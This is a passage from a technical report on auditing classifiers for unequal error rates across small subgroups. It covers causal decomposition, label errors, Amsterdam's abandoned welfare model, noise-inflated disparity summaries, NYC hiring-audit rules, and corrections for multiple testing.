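Honest claimants have an average risk of 33.3% in D and 24.4% in C. The FPR gap of 22.2 points is 2.5 times that 8.9-point difference, so D's gap breaks the rule if λ is below 2.5. In the example with risks of 51% and 49%, the cut-off for λ is 50.

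Menghani and colleagues calculate λ by adding the cost of a false positive to the cost of a false negative, then dividing the sum by the cost assigned to an imbalance between groups. If all three costs are equal, λ is 2 and D's gap is too large. If a false negative (a missed fraud) costs twice as much as each of the other two costs, λ is 3 and the gap is acceptable. The auditor therefore has to state a value judgment that a plain adjustment for risk would leave unstated.

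The IJDI-Scan algorithm searches for the subgroup that most clearly breaks the rule. For false positives, it keeps only people whose true label is negative. It sets each person's expected chance of being flagged to the overall FPR plus λ times the difference between their estimated risk and the average. It then looks for the subgroup whose flags most exceed expectation, much as Conditional Bias Scan does.

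One experiment inflated the predictions for a random subgroup of COMPAS defendants. When the inflation was slight, the scan detected the subgroup best at intermediate values of λ. With λ at zero, subgroups with high base rates scored higher than the planted one, and with a large λ, the rule discounted the planted bias as well. On the actual COMPAS scores, the scan mainly flagged younger and Black defendants. With a larger λ and several rounds of correction, it also found subtler problems, such as bias against younger women.

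The scan needs an estimate of each person's true risk, which Menghani and colleagues get from a separate model trained on the recorded outcomes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the model will overestimate that group's risk, and the scan will fail to report a gap that the inflated estimate appears to justify.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

A causal analysis asks how group membership comes to affect the flags. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, divide a gap in error rates into three parts:

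- The direct part arises because the classifier uses group membership itself.
- The indirect part passes through features that group membership influences.
- The spurious part comes from features that go along with group membership but are not results of it.

The two groups in the fraud test set can illustrate the split with some invented details. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of honest claimants at baseline, and the chance rises by 10 points for missing payslips, 5 points for a city address and 2 points for belonging to group B. Members of B have payslips missing more often because of the jobs open to them. They also live in cities more often, for reasons unrelated to their membership. The auditor changes A's honest claimants into B's one step at a time:

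| Honest claimants | Payslips missing | City address | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as they are | 30% | 40% | 10.0% |
| A, if the classifier took them for members of B | 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
| A, if they had also had B's job prospects | 40% | 40% | 13.0% |
| B as they are | 40% | 46.7% | 13.3% |

Of the 3.3-point gap, 2.0 points are direct, 1.0 is indirect and 0.3 is spurious. The parts add up to the gap for any form of classifier.

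The two middle rows describe people who don't exist, so the auditor must infer their FPRs. That requires a correct diagram of what causes what. No unmeasured factor can link missing payslips to group membership or to fraud. Missing payslips also must not lead anyone to commit fraud, though fraud can cause payslips to go missing. This condition is hard to meet because many useful features help cause the outcome they predict. Zhang and Bareinboim assumed that prior convictions influence reoffending, so they could estimate the direct part only for COMPAS classifiers trained without that feature.

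*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) explains that two causal models can have the same diagram and fit the same data, yet give different answers. More data won't show which is right. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead looks for the range of answers consistent with the data. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may be too wide to act on.

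Where the assumptions hold, the split can reveal parts that cancel. In an analysis of death rates in intensive care, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) found that the rate for non-Indigenous patients was 0.4 points lower than for Indigenous patients. This gap was the sum of an indirect part of −2.7 points, a direct part of +0.5 and a confounded (spurious) part of +1.8. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier to halve the overall FPR gap, from 47.6 to 23.8 points. The direct part, which ran in the opposite direction to the gap, grew from 38.1 to 62.0 points, so narrowing the gap had made the classifier depend more on group membership itself.

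Even a correct split of the gap doesn't show which parts are unfair. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that uses education and hobbies, both of which may differ by sex. An employer might defend using education but not a hobby that serves as a stand-in for sex, and the indirect part of the gap combines the effects of both.

### Faults in the data that imitate a gap

All these methods treat the recorded labels as true. In the fraud test set, the classifier flagged 16 of the 40 younger claimants in B whom investigators recorded as honest. If 13 of those 16 had actually committed fraud that the investigators couldn't prove, the FPR would be 3/27, or 11%, close to A's 10%. Before anyone retrains the classifier, a second investigator could reopen the 16 files and check whether that many labels could plausibly be wrong.

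Labels can also consistently record the wrong thing. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites a health-care algorithm that used patients' past use of care as a stand-in for their medical need, which contributed to racial and ethnic disparities in who received help. If one group gets less care for the same illness, an audit that uses recorded care as the label will count some decisions to pass over patients who needed help as correct.

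The measured gap can also be wrong when an agency learns the truth about only some claims. Suppose it investigates every flagged claim, but only 10% of A's unflagged claims and 25% of B's, chosen at random. In A, investigators would confirm 160 false positives and 144 true negatives, for an apparent FPR of 53%. In B, they would confirm 48 false positives and 78 true negatives, for an apparent FPR of 38%. Group A's rate would look much higher, although its true rate is lower (10% against 13.3%). The agency can correct this by counting each unflagged claim it investigated ten times in A and four times in B. If staff chose which claims to investigate by instinct, the agency wouldn't know what weights to use.

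Sometimes the auditor has to guess who belongs to each group. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and the makeup of their neighborhood to estimate their probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Each person then counts toward every group in proportion to those probabilities. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the resulting bias in the FNR depends on how wrong the guesses are among missed cases and among caught cases.

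Errors in guessing people's groups tend to shrink a gap when they are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If the auditor assigned a random 10% of each group in the test set to the other group, the FNR gap would shrink from 8.6 to 6.2 points. Other errors can enlarge it. If the only errors were that ten of A's missed frauds were assigned to B, the gap would grow to 15.4 points. Since the auditor can't observe these errors, Wastvedt and colleagues recommend recalculating the rates for a plausible range of errors and reporting how much the result changes.

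### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model shows how a gap can change between a test and real use. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch disasters in which biased algorithms had harmed innocent people. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information. In testing, reweighting the training data had removed most of the nationality gap.

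The city then said in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than its existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. The city also expected the model to choose applications for investigation better than its staff did. It planned to decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

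The pilot, on live applications, contradicted both expectations. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, reported that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says that the model was biased against women, among other groups, in the pilot, and that the findings led the city to abandon it. The Digital Speaker's newsletter *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the model first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. The newsletter is a weaker source than the investigation, but its account of women agrees with the Fund's.

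A change of direction like this has several possible explanations. Live applicants may have had a different mix of cases from the people in the city's historical training data. The labels in that data may have reflected which applications staff chose to investigate, and how thoroughly. Reweighting for nationality may have moved errors onto other people, as it did with full-time parents in testing. The change could also be due to chance if the pilot included few people from some groups. We can't tell from the error rates alone which of these explanations apply. If the city had reweighted again to protect women and Dutch nationals, it would have been assuming that the pilot's gaps would last longer than the first ones had.

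## How small subgroups produce false findings

Chance may explain why Amsterdam's gaps changed direction in the pilot, and an auditor has to consider it for any gap in a small subgroup. Chance can move a rate more when its effective sample size is small, and that size is smaller than the subgroup. B-younger contains 60 claims, but its FPR uses only the 40 honest ones and its FNR only the 20 fraudulent ones.

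| Rate | Errors | Cases | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, A | 160 | 1,600 | 10% | 9–12% |
| FPR, B-older | 32 | 320 | 10% | 7–14% |
| FPR, B-younger | 16 | 40 | 40% | 26–55% |
| FNR, A | 80 | 400 | 20% | 16–24% |
| FNR, B-older | 36 | 120 | 30% | 23–39% |
| FNR, B-younger | 4 | 20 | 20% | 8–42% |

A 95% interval is a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. (These use Wilson's formula, which copes better with small counts than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors".)

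B-younger and A have the same measured FNR, but this doesn't show that the classifier catches fraud equally well in both. The interval for B-younger runs from 8% to 42%, so the classifier might miss younger fraudsters in B less than half as often as fraudsters in A, or twice as often. Assigning B-younger none of B's FNR gap is correct for these 20 frauds but is weak evidence about future ones.

The interval for B-younger's FPR is almost as wide, but all of it lies well above A's 10%. A small sample can therefore show that a gap exists while leaving its size very uncertain.

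An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. With 80 frauds and the same 20% FNR, B-younger's interval would be 13% to 30%, half as wide. At the present mix of claims, finding 80 frauds in B-younger would mean determining whether each of 10,000 claims was fraudulent, instead of 2,500.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

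Suppose an auditor tests 20 subgroups with 20 honest claimants each, and the classifier's true FPR is 10% in all of them. On average, it flags two honest claimants per subgroup. The chance that it flags five or more in a given subgroup, making the measured FPR at least 25%, is 4.3%. The chance that this happens in none of the 20 subgroups is 0.957^20, or 41%, so the auditor has a 59% chance of measuring an FPR of 25% or more in at least one.

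The highest measured FPR among the 20 subgroups averages 24%, and there is a 93% chance that at least one subgroup shows an FPR of zero. The gap between the highest and lowest rates averages about 24 points, even though the classifier treats every subgroup identically. With 200 honest claimants in each subgroup, the highest rate would average about 14%.

If the auditor tests the worst subgroup again on new claims, its FPR will average 10%, because the bad luck that put it at the top of the list doesn't carry over. So a developer who adjusts the classifier for that subgroup and then retests it on new claims will usually see an improvement even if the adjustment did nothing. A fairer check would run the old and new versions on the same new claims.

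The overstatement persists even when subgroups really do differ. If ten of the 20 subgroups have a true FPR of 5% and the other ten have 15%, the worst measured rate averages 28%, nearly twice the highest true rate. The auditor would correctly conclude that the classifier treats some subgroups worse than others, but would greatly overestimate the difference.

Search algorithms make this worse because they choose from thousands of combinations. In the COMPAS data, the highest FPR that DivExplorer found at its lower minimum subgroup size was 68%, for young men with long records. That rate is based on only about 22 people who did not reoffend, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 84%. Even the low end is far above the overall FPR of 9%, so the excess is probably real. But the true rate is probably below 68%, because the search picked this subgroup for being the most extreme.

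Error rates are almost meaningless in the smallest subgroups. If a subgroup has one honest claimant, its measured FPR can only be 0% or 100%, and if its underlying rate matched A's, it would come out at 100% one time in ten. Ferrara and colleagues point out that a subgroup of a few cases may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks.

### Summary figures that exaggerate disparity

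Noise also inflates summary figures that don't single out the worst group. Lum and colleagues examined six of them, including the variance of the groups' rates. Each group's measured rate is correct on average, but a summary measures how far apart the rates are and can't fall below the value that means "no disparity". When the true rates are equal, noise can therefore only raise the summary.

Chance produces a gap even with only two groups. If A and B had the same true FNR, the absolute gap between their measured FNRs would still average about 3.3 percentage points, given the current number of frauds in each group.

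For the variance, the overstatement has an exact formula:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a rate. Its square is rate × (1 − rate) / effective sample size. In the example with 20 identical subgroups, each subgroup has a rate of 0.1 and an effective sample size of 20, so the squared standard error is 0.1 × 0.9 / 20, or 0.0045. The measured variance between subgroups therefore averages 0.0045, a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, although the true variance is zero.

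The other five summaries have no simple formula like this, so Lum and colleagues simulated them. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups with known true rates. Every summary was too high on average, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a classifier treats people less equally across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if the true variation were the same. Retraining the classifier to fix a disparity that doesn't exist may make it less accurate for everyone.

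Given this formula, one remedy is to estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it from the measured variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers later adopted it for combining results from many studies. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

### Why the bootstrap fails

A corrected estimate still needs an interval, which analysts commonly compute with the bootstrap. The analyst treats the test set as the population, draws a sample with replacement from each group, the same size as that group, and recalculates the summary. After repeating this hundreds of times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

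For disparity summaries, this adds noise to noise. The measured rates already differ from the true ones by chance, and resampling scatters the new rates around the measured ones. For a group of *n* cases with true rate μ, Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a resampled rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

The second term is tiny unless *n* is very small, so the noise is almost twice what it was in the original test. Subtracting the usual correction from each resample removes only about half of this noise. The "double-corrected" estimator instead subtracts an estimate of the whole expression, averaged across groups.

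They checked the intervals by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups, 1,000 times for each of four scenarios. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true rate was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. An interval that deserves the label "95%" should contain the true variance in about 95% of the simulations:

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
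|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups were equal, the true variance was zero. The uncorrected intervals could not contain it, because a hundred measured rates that vary by chance always have a variance above zero. Correcting once didn't help in those scenarios because the remaining noise still kept every interval above zero.

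Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data set, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They tested it on 30% of the records, and some groups in that test set were very small. American Indian and Eskimo people (the data set's category) made up 0.9% of it, and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 records. Only the high earners in each group count toward its true positive rate.

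With ordinary bootstrap intervals, the true positive rate varied significantly by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so they were consistent with equal rates but didn't show that the rates were equal. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee that a system is fair.

The correction can miss a gap that affects a large group when another group is very small. In the fraud test set, with A, B-older and B-younger as the groups, the correction only lowers the variance of the FPR from 0.0300 to 0.0279. The variance of the FNR is 0.0033, but the average squared standard error is 0.0034, so the corrected variance is zero. B-younger, which has only 20 frauds, contributes nearly four-fifths of that average. If the auditor leaves B-younger out, the corrected variance of the FNR between A and B-older is 0.0039, equivalent to a standard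 deviation of 6.3 percentage points. An auditor who reports the corrected summary should therefore also report each group's rate and interval.

### A moderation classifier with twelve test cases

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) show how few relevant cases a large data set can contain. They audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children, after rebuilding part of its data processing from the published description. Of the 790 clips in the test set, software identified 482 as Vietnamese and 234 as English, and could not identify the language of the other 74.

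A false positive is a safe clip that the classifier flags, so only the 200 safe clips count toward the FPR:

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6–16% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3–20% |
| Undetected | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5–45% |

The largest gap, 8.0 points between undetected and English clips, is based on 58 clips and six errors across both groups. If the classifier had flagged one fewer safe clip in the undetected group, that group's FPR would have been 8.3%, slightly below the rate for English. A formal test gave a p-value of 0.59, so if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a result at least this uneven 59% of the time.

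That result doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Subasi and Chudziak estimated the test's power, the probability that it would detect a gap of this size if the gap were real, at about 11%. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap with this many clips, the FPR for undetected clips would have to be around 45% to 50%. Even in the comparison between Vietnamese and English clips, with 188 safe clips in total, the Vietnamese FPR would have to be about 27% to 30%. An auditor who reported "no significant difference" without these figures would give a false impression of equal treatment.

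They therefore also looked for differences at two earlier stages, where they could use all 790 clips. The classifier uses at most 64 word pieces (short fragments of text) from the speech and on-screen writing in each clip, and Vietnamese takes more pieces for the same number of characters. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip, a statistically significant difference. At the next stage, a simple model could identify a clip's language group far better than chance from the classifier's internal representation of the text, but not from its representation of the video.

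Subasi and Chudziak argue that auditing only final decisions means relying on the least evidence. This is a useful point, but their earlier findings don't confirm the FPR gap. The significant difference in how much text was kept was between Vietnamese and English clips, whose FPRs differ by only 1.2 points. Clips in an undetected language lost the most text, but that group was again too small for a precise estimate. A representation of text can also be expected to reveal the text's language, and this alone harms nobody. Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the classifier with a higher text limit, which would be necessary to find out whether the cut changes any decisions. However, the limit is easy to change, and a developer could reasonably raise it before the FPR evidence is conclusive.

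### Leaving small groups out

An auditor who worries about noise may drop the small groups. This avoids false alarms, but the auditor will also miss any real problem in those groups. In New York City, employers may use software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the law allows the auditor to leave out small groups.

The test compares selection rates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a category's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor divides this rate by that of the most selected category to get an "impact ratio". Neither figure depends on whether an applicant would have been good at the job, so an auditor can't calculate an FPR or FNR from them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection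 in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) understand why the city chose a measure that needs no true labels, but call it limited and misleading if the goal is to assess fairness.

After public comments on its second draft, the department let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that this is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. Auditors must still justify the exclusion and publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

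The 2% threshold for excluding a group is a share of the data, like DivExplorer's minimum support, so it doesn't measure how much data there is on the group. Yet auditors usually justify exclusions by saying they have too little data, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells such audits. In one worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men among 168 applicants exceed 2%, so the auditor must report their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives the highest possible ratio, 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67, well below the four-fifths mark. In another example, 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants among 2,584 fall below 2%, so the auditor may leave them out, even though their group is ten times as large.

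B-younger makes up 2.4% of the claims in the fraud test set. If the auditor added 600 claims from group A, B-younger's share would fall below the 2% threshold, but its 40 honest claimants and 20 frauds would provide as much evidence about the group as before.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the law and found that the exclusion frequently left no impact ratio for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, or for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite census figures that put women of two or more races at 1.8% of the city's population, or nearly 130,000 people, and recommend abolishing the exclusion. That seems right, since an auditor can report a small category's ratio with an interval, and readers could see from a very wide interval how little the data show.

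Missing demographic data can matter more than sampling noise. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one category. In the city's example with 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, another 250 applicants had no recorded race or sex. By the same method, the reported ratio of 0.85 could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78. That assumption is extreme, but an interval based only on the 41 known applicants would still be too narrow.

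### Merging them

Merging small groups keeps their members in the audit and gives a more precise rate, but that rate describes the combined group. Combining B's two age groups gives an FPR of 13.3% with an interval of 10% to 17%, about a quarter as wide as B-younger's. But neither age group has an FPR near 13.3%, and B-younger's 40% is far outside the interval. A category such as "other ethnicities" can mislead in the same way if the classifier treats one of its groups badly and another well.

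The auditor should decide which subgroups to merge before seeing the results, and should have a reason to expect their error rates to be similar. Otherwise, the auditor could hide one subgroup's high error rate by averaging it with lower ones. Some statistical methods instead keep a separate estimate for each small subgroup and use data from the other subgroups to adjust it.

New York's rules also let auditors pool applicants from several employers who use the same tool. This produces larger samples, but employers may set different cut-offs for the same score. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it. An employer may also use test data if there is too little historical data. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so even a large sample gave no evidence about how the tool treats anyone.

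*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup that is too small to test as unresolved rather than fair. An auditor can publish the subgroup's counts and interval, and say how large a gap the test could have detected. Collecting more data may settle the question. The paper suggests using other evidence if that is impractical and someone suspects harm, such as the features a classifier uses and the documented practices around it. For B-younger's FNR, an auditor could check whether the fraud score relies on a long payment history, which younger claimants are less likely to have. This check could reveal a weakness that 20 frauds are too few to show, though it would not measure the FNR.

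## Testing which subgroup findings hold up

Auditors checking for unequal treatment often test the overall gap between groups first, and look at subgroups only if that gap is statistically significant (usually a p-value below 0.05). In the fraud test set, this procedure would miss the strongest finding.

### Why the overall test makes a poor gate

The usual test divides a gap by its standard error. The 3.3-point FPR gap between A and B is 1.86 times its standard error (p = 0.06), so the auditor doesn't examine it further. The 8.6-point FNR gap is 2.10 times its standard error (p = 0.036), so the auditor then tests the FNR in B's two age groups. B-older's FNR is ten points above A's, with a p-value of 0.021, or 0.042 after doubling to allow for two tests.

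The auditor would therefore report that the classifier misses too many older fraudsters in B, and would never test the FPR of B's younger claimants. But if those claimants had the same true FPR as A, 16 or more wrong flags among 40 would occur in about one in a million samples. The overall test doesn't detect this difference because it averages the 40 younger claimants with 320 older ones.

A chi-squared test avoids the averaging by comparing A, B-older and B-younger at once. It measures how much the groups' counts differ from those expected if all three had the same rate. For the FPR, the test statistic is 37.2. If the three rates were equal, it would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time.

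An overall test becomes less able to detect a single bad subgroup as the number of subgroups grows. Suppose the auditor compares 20 subgroups with a known reference rate, and one has a gap 3.2 times its standard error. Its p-value is 0.0014, which stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by 20 to correct for the number of comparisons. The overall test instead squares each subgroup's ratio of gap to standard error and adds up the results. The bad subgroup contributes 10.2, and noise in the other 19 contributes 19 on average. The average total is therefore 29.2, below the 31.4 needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

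Testing subgroups only after a significant overall test limits false alarms, because the overall test is significant only 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. Correcting the subgroup tests for multiple comparisons gives similar protection without hiding the result for B-younger. The auditor can then report the overall and subgroup results together, without making either depend on the other.

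### Correcting for four comparisons

Testing both error rates in both of B's age groups takes four comparisons with A. If all four true gaps were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Two standard corrections reduce this chance by lowering the cut-off.

| Comparison with A | Errors | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
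|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, B-younger | 16 of 40 | 30 | 0.000001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| FNR, B-older | 36 of 120 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| FPR, B-older | 32 of 320 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| FNR, B-younger | 4 of 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. B-younger's FPR passes easily, but B-older's FNR fails because its p-value of 0.021 is above 0.05/3, or 0.0167.

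The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/4, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/4 and so on, then accepts the largest p-value that passes and all those smaller than it. B-older's FNR now passes because its p-value, 0.021, is below the second threshold, 0.025.

Benjamini-Hochberg is reasonable for an auditor who wants a list of leads for investigators and can tolerate a few false ones. An auditor about to accuse an agency in public should prefer Holm. B-older's finding is fragile even under Benjamini-Hochberg. If the auditor had made a fifth comparison and found nothing, the second cut-off would have been 0.02, and B-older would have failed both tests. The auditor therefore has to fix the list of comparisons in advance and can't later drop the ones that found nothing.

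With a quarter of the data and the same rates, the classifier would flag 4 of B-younger's 10 honest claimants and 40 of A's 400. B-younger's FPR would still be 40%, but the p-value would rise to 0.015, or 0.06 after Holm's correction, so the finding would not survive. That p-value, like B-younger's p-values in the table, comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly. The large-sample formula would give 0.002 for the same counts, and the finding would wrongly appear to survive correction.

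Comparing every pair of subgroups requires a much stricter correction. The 32 subgroups in Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes records form 496 pairs, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0001 to pass. The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) compares each subgroup with only one other group, which differs on every attribute, and applies Holm's correction. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This reduces the number of tests, but a gap could then come from sex, age or the two together.

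In one of Sutariya and Petersen's case studies, the rate at which a model wrongly reported "no finding" on chest X-rays differed significantly between racial groups, but the quality of its ranking (the AUC) did not. The groups' ROC curves were similar, but the same threshold fell at different points on them. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results, known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

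### Certifying some subgroups and flagging others

An auditor may want to certify subgroups that a classifier treats acceptably as well as flag those it doesn't. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) certify a subgroup when they can bound its gap, and flag it when they can show that its gap exceeds a tolerance. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they require all certificates to be correct simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but require only a low false discovery rate for flags.

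Certificates require a margin of error for every subgroup, chosen so that all the resulting bounds hold at the same time. A single margin, bootstrapped from the largest error across all subgroups, doesn't work because rates in tiny subgroups vary too much for the bootstrap to estimate that error properly. Even a correct estimate would give every subgroup a margin as wide as the smallest one requires.

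Cherian and Candès fix this in two stages. They first multiply each subgroup's error by the square of its share of the data, which steadies the small ones, and bootstrap the largest of these products. Call the resulting value *t*. The lower bound for a subgroup is then

lower bound = measured gap − *t* / share²

This is valid but nearly useless for small subgroups. A has 40 times as many honest claimants as B-younger, so B-younger's margin would be 1,600 times as wide as A's. The second stage rescales the errors before the bootstrap so that the ratio of two subgroups' margins grows only with the square root of the ratio of their sizes. B-younger's margin would then be about 6.3 times as wide as A's, assuming the errors are equally spread in both groups. The rescaling works fully only for subgroups above a minimum share, set at 1% in the paper. Below that the margin widens quickly, and a subgroup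 with a 0.5% share gets a margin four times as wide as one with 1%.

Rescaling makes the bounds slightly looser for the largest groups but much tighter for the others. In a simulation with 400 test cases, the rescaled bounds certified 43% of the subgroups whose error was low enough, compared with 15% for the unscaled bounds. With 100 cases, all the bounds held together 84% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so the guarantee is weaker in small test sets.

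Cherian and Candès flag subgroups by computing a p-value for each one, testing whether its gap exceeds the tolerance rather than zero, and applying Benjamini-Hochberg. Subgroups such as "women" and "women under 25" overlap, which could make the procedure unreliable, but they prove that it still works in large samples for yes-or-no outcomes such as flags, if the reference rate is known. In their test on Californian income data, with 89 subgroups and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the actual rate never exceeded 4.5%. It stays low because few subgroups have a gap exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

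Their COMPAS audit covers 6,781 defendants in 58 subgroups (48 in one passage of the paper) defined by race, sex and age. They looked for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average, again with a 10% target. Among Black defendants, the method flagged the younger ones. But it flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, whatever its race, so the disparity also varies with age.

The audit also tested Northpointe's defense that a high score was about equally likely to be right for either race. With 90% confidence, precision was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Simultaneous intervals for the 58 subgroups supported this defense for several groups of Black defendants but not all. The audit also flagged three subgroups whose precision was more than five points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group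 contains the next, so the three flags may be a single finding.

A 10% false discovery rate applies to the list of flags as a whole, so a reader can't conclude that a particular flag has a 90% chance of being right. The flags that barely passed are the most likely to be wrong.

### Tests that change with the size of the subgroup

A large-sample formula can mislead, as the quarter-sized test set showed. In their audit, Ferrara and colleagues choose the test for each subgroup by counting the flagged and unflagged people inside and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which adds one to each count, draws thousands of sets of true rates that could plausibly have produced the data, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as an interval. They report a violation if the interval excludes zero. They focus mainly on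 gaps in flagging rates but show that the same approach works for error rates.

B-younger has 16 flagged and 24 unflagged honest claimants, so it gets the Bayesian test. The test estimates that its FPR is 16 to 46 points higher than everyone else's.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a subgroup is too small for the test to detect any violation. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 90% of all applicants. Rejecting everyone in a subgroup of 20 is the worst possible treatment, but it would happen by chance 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The test can detect a violation only if the subgroup has at least 35 people and all of them are rejected. Much smaller subgroups are enough when rejections are rarer. In a subgroup of ten, nine rejections are enough if the tool rejects half of all applicants, and six are enough if it rejects 30%.

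An audit of a very selective tool can't detect discrimination against small groups, however severe, though it can easily detect favoritism toward them. By contrast, an audit of a fraud classifier that flags few people can show that it flags a small subgroup too often, but not too rarely.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with the usual fixed threshold by splitting COMPAS and the Adult census data at random 20 times. One small COMPAS subgroup failed a ten-point threshold in about half of the splits, while their test never found a violation. One large subgroup in the census data passed the threshold every time because its gap stayed under ten points, but their test detected the gap.

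Their test gives a yes or no, which treats a barely significant gap the same as a huge one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the verdict with a score called the significant excess. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the fraud example, using Ferrara and colleagues' intervals and comparing each subgroup with everyone else:

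| | Measured gap (points) | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, B-younger | 30 | 16 to 46 | 16 |
| FNR, B-older | 10 | 1 to 19 | 1 |
| FPR, B-younger, with a quarter of the data | 30 | 6 to 59 | 6 |

All three count as violations before any correction for multiple tests, but the scores show that the evidence supports a serious gap in the first row and hardly any gap in the second. The third row shows a drawback of these scores. The score drops from 16 to 6 because the auditor has less data, even though the classifier treats younger claimants exactly as badly as before.

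The same paper averages the scores over all subgroups to rank classifiers. A subgroup too small to test scores zero, just as a fairly treated one does, so an agency could lower its average by collecting less data. Two classifiers' averages are comparable if the auditor tests both on the same people.

### Testing against a tolerance

Large samples cause the opposite problem for tests that check only whether a gap is zero, so tests need a tolerance for small gaps as well as a p-value. With 100,000 honest claimants in each of two groups and FPRs near 10%, for example, a gap of 0.3 points would be statistically significant, though hardly anyone would call it unfair.

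Two audit methods from 2026 use empirical likelihood, which needs neither resampling nor an assumed distribution. The analyst gives each case in a subgroup an equal weight, then changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted rate equals some proposed value. If the weights have to change a lot, the proposed value is implausible. Each of B-younger's 40 honest claimants starts with a weight of 2.5%. To bring the FPR down to A's 10%, the 16 flagged claimants must fall to about 0.6% each and the other 24 must rise to 3.75%. The test statistic is

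−2 × sum over all 40 of ln(new weight / old weight) = 24.9

If the true FPR were 10%, this would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time.

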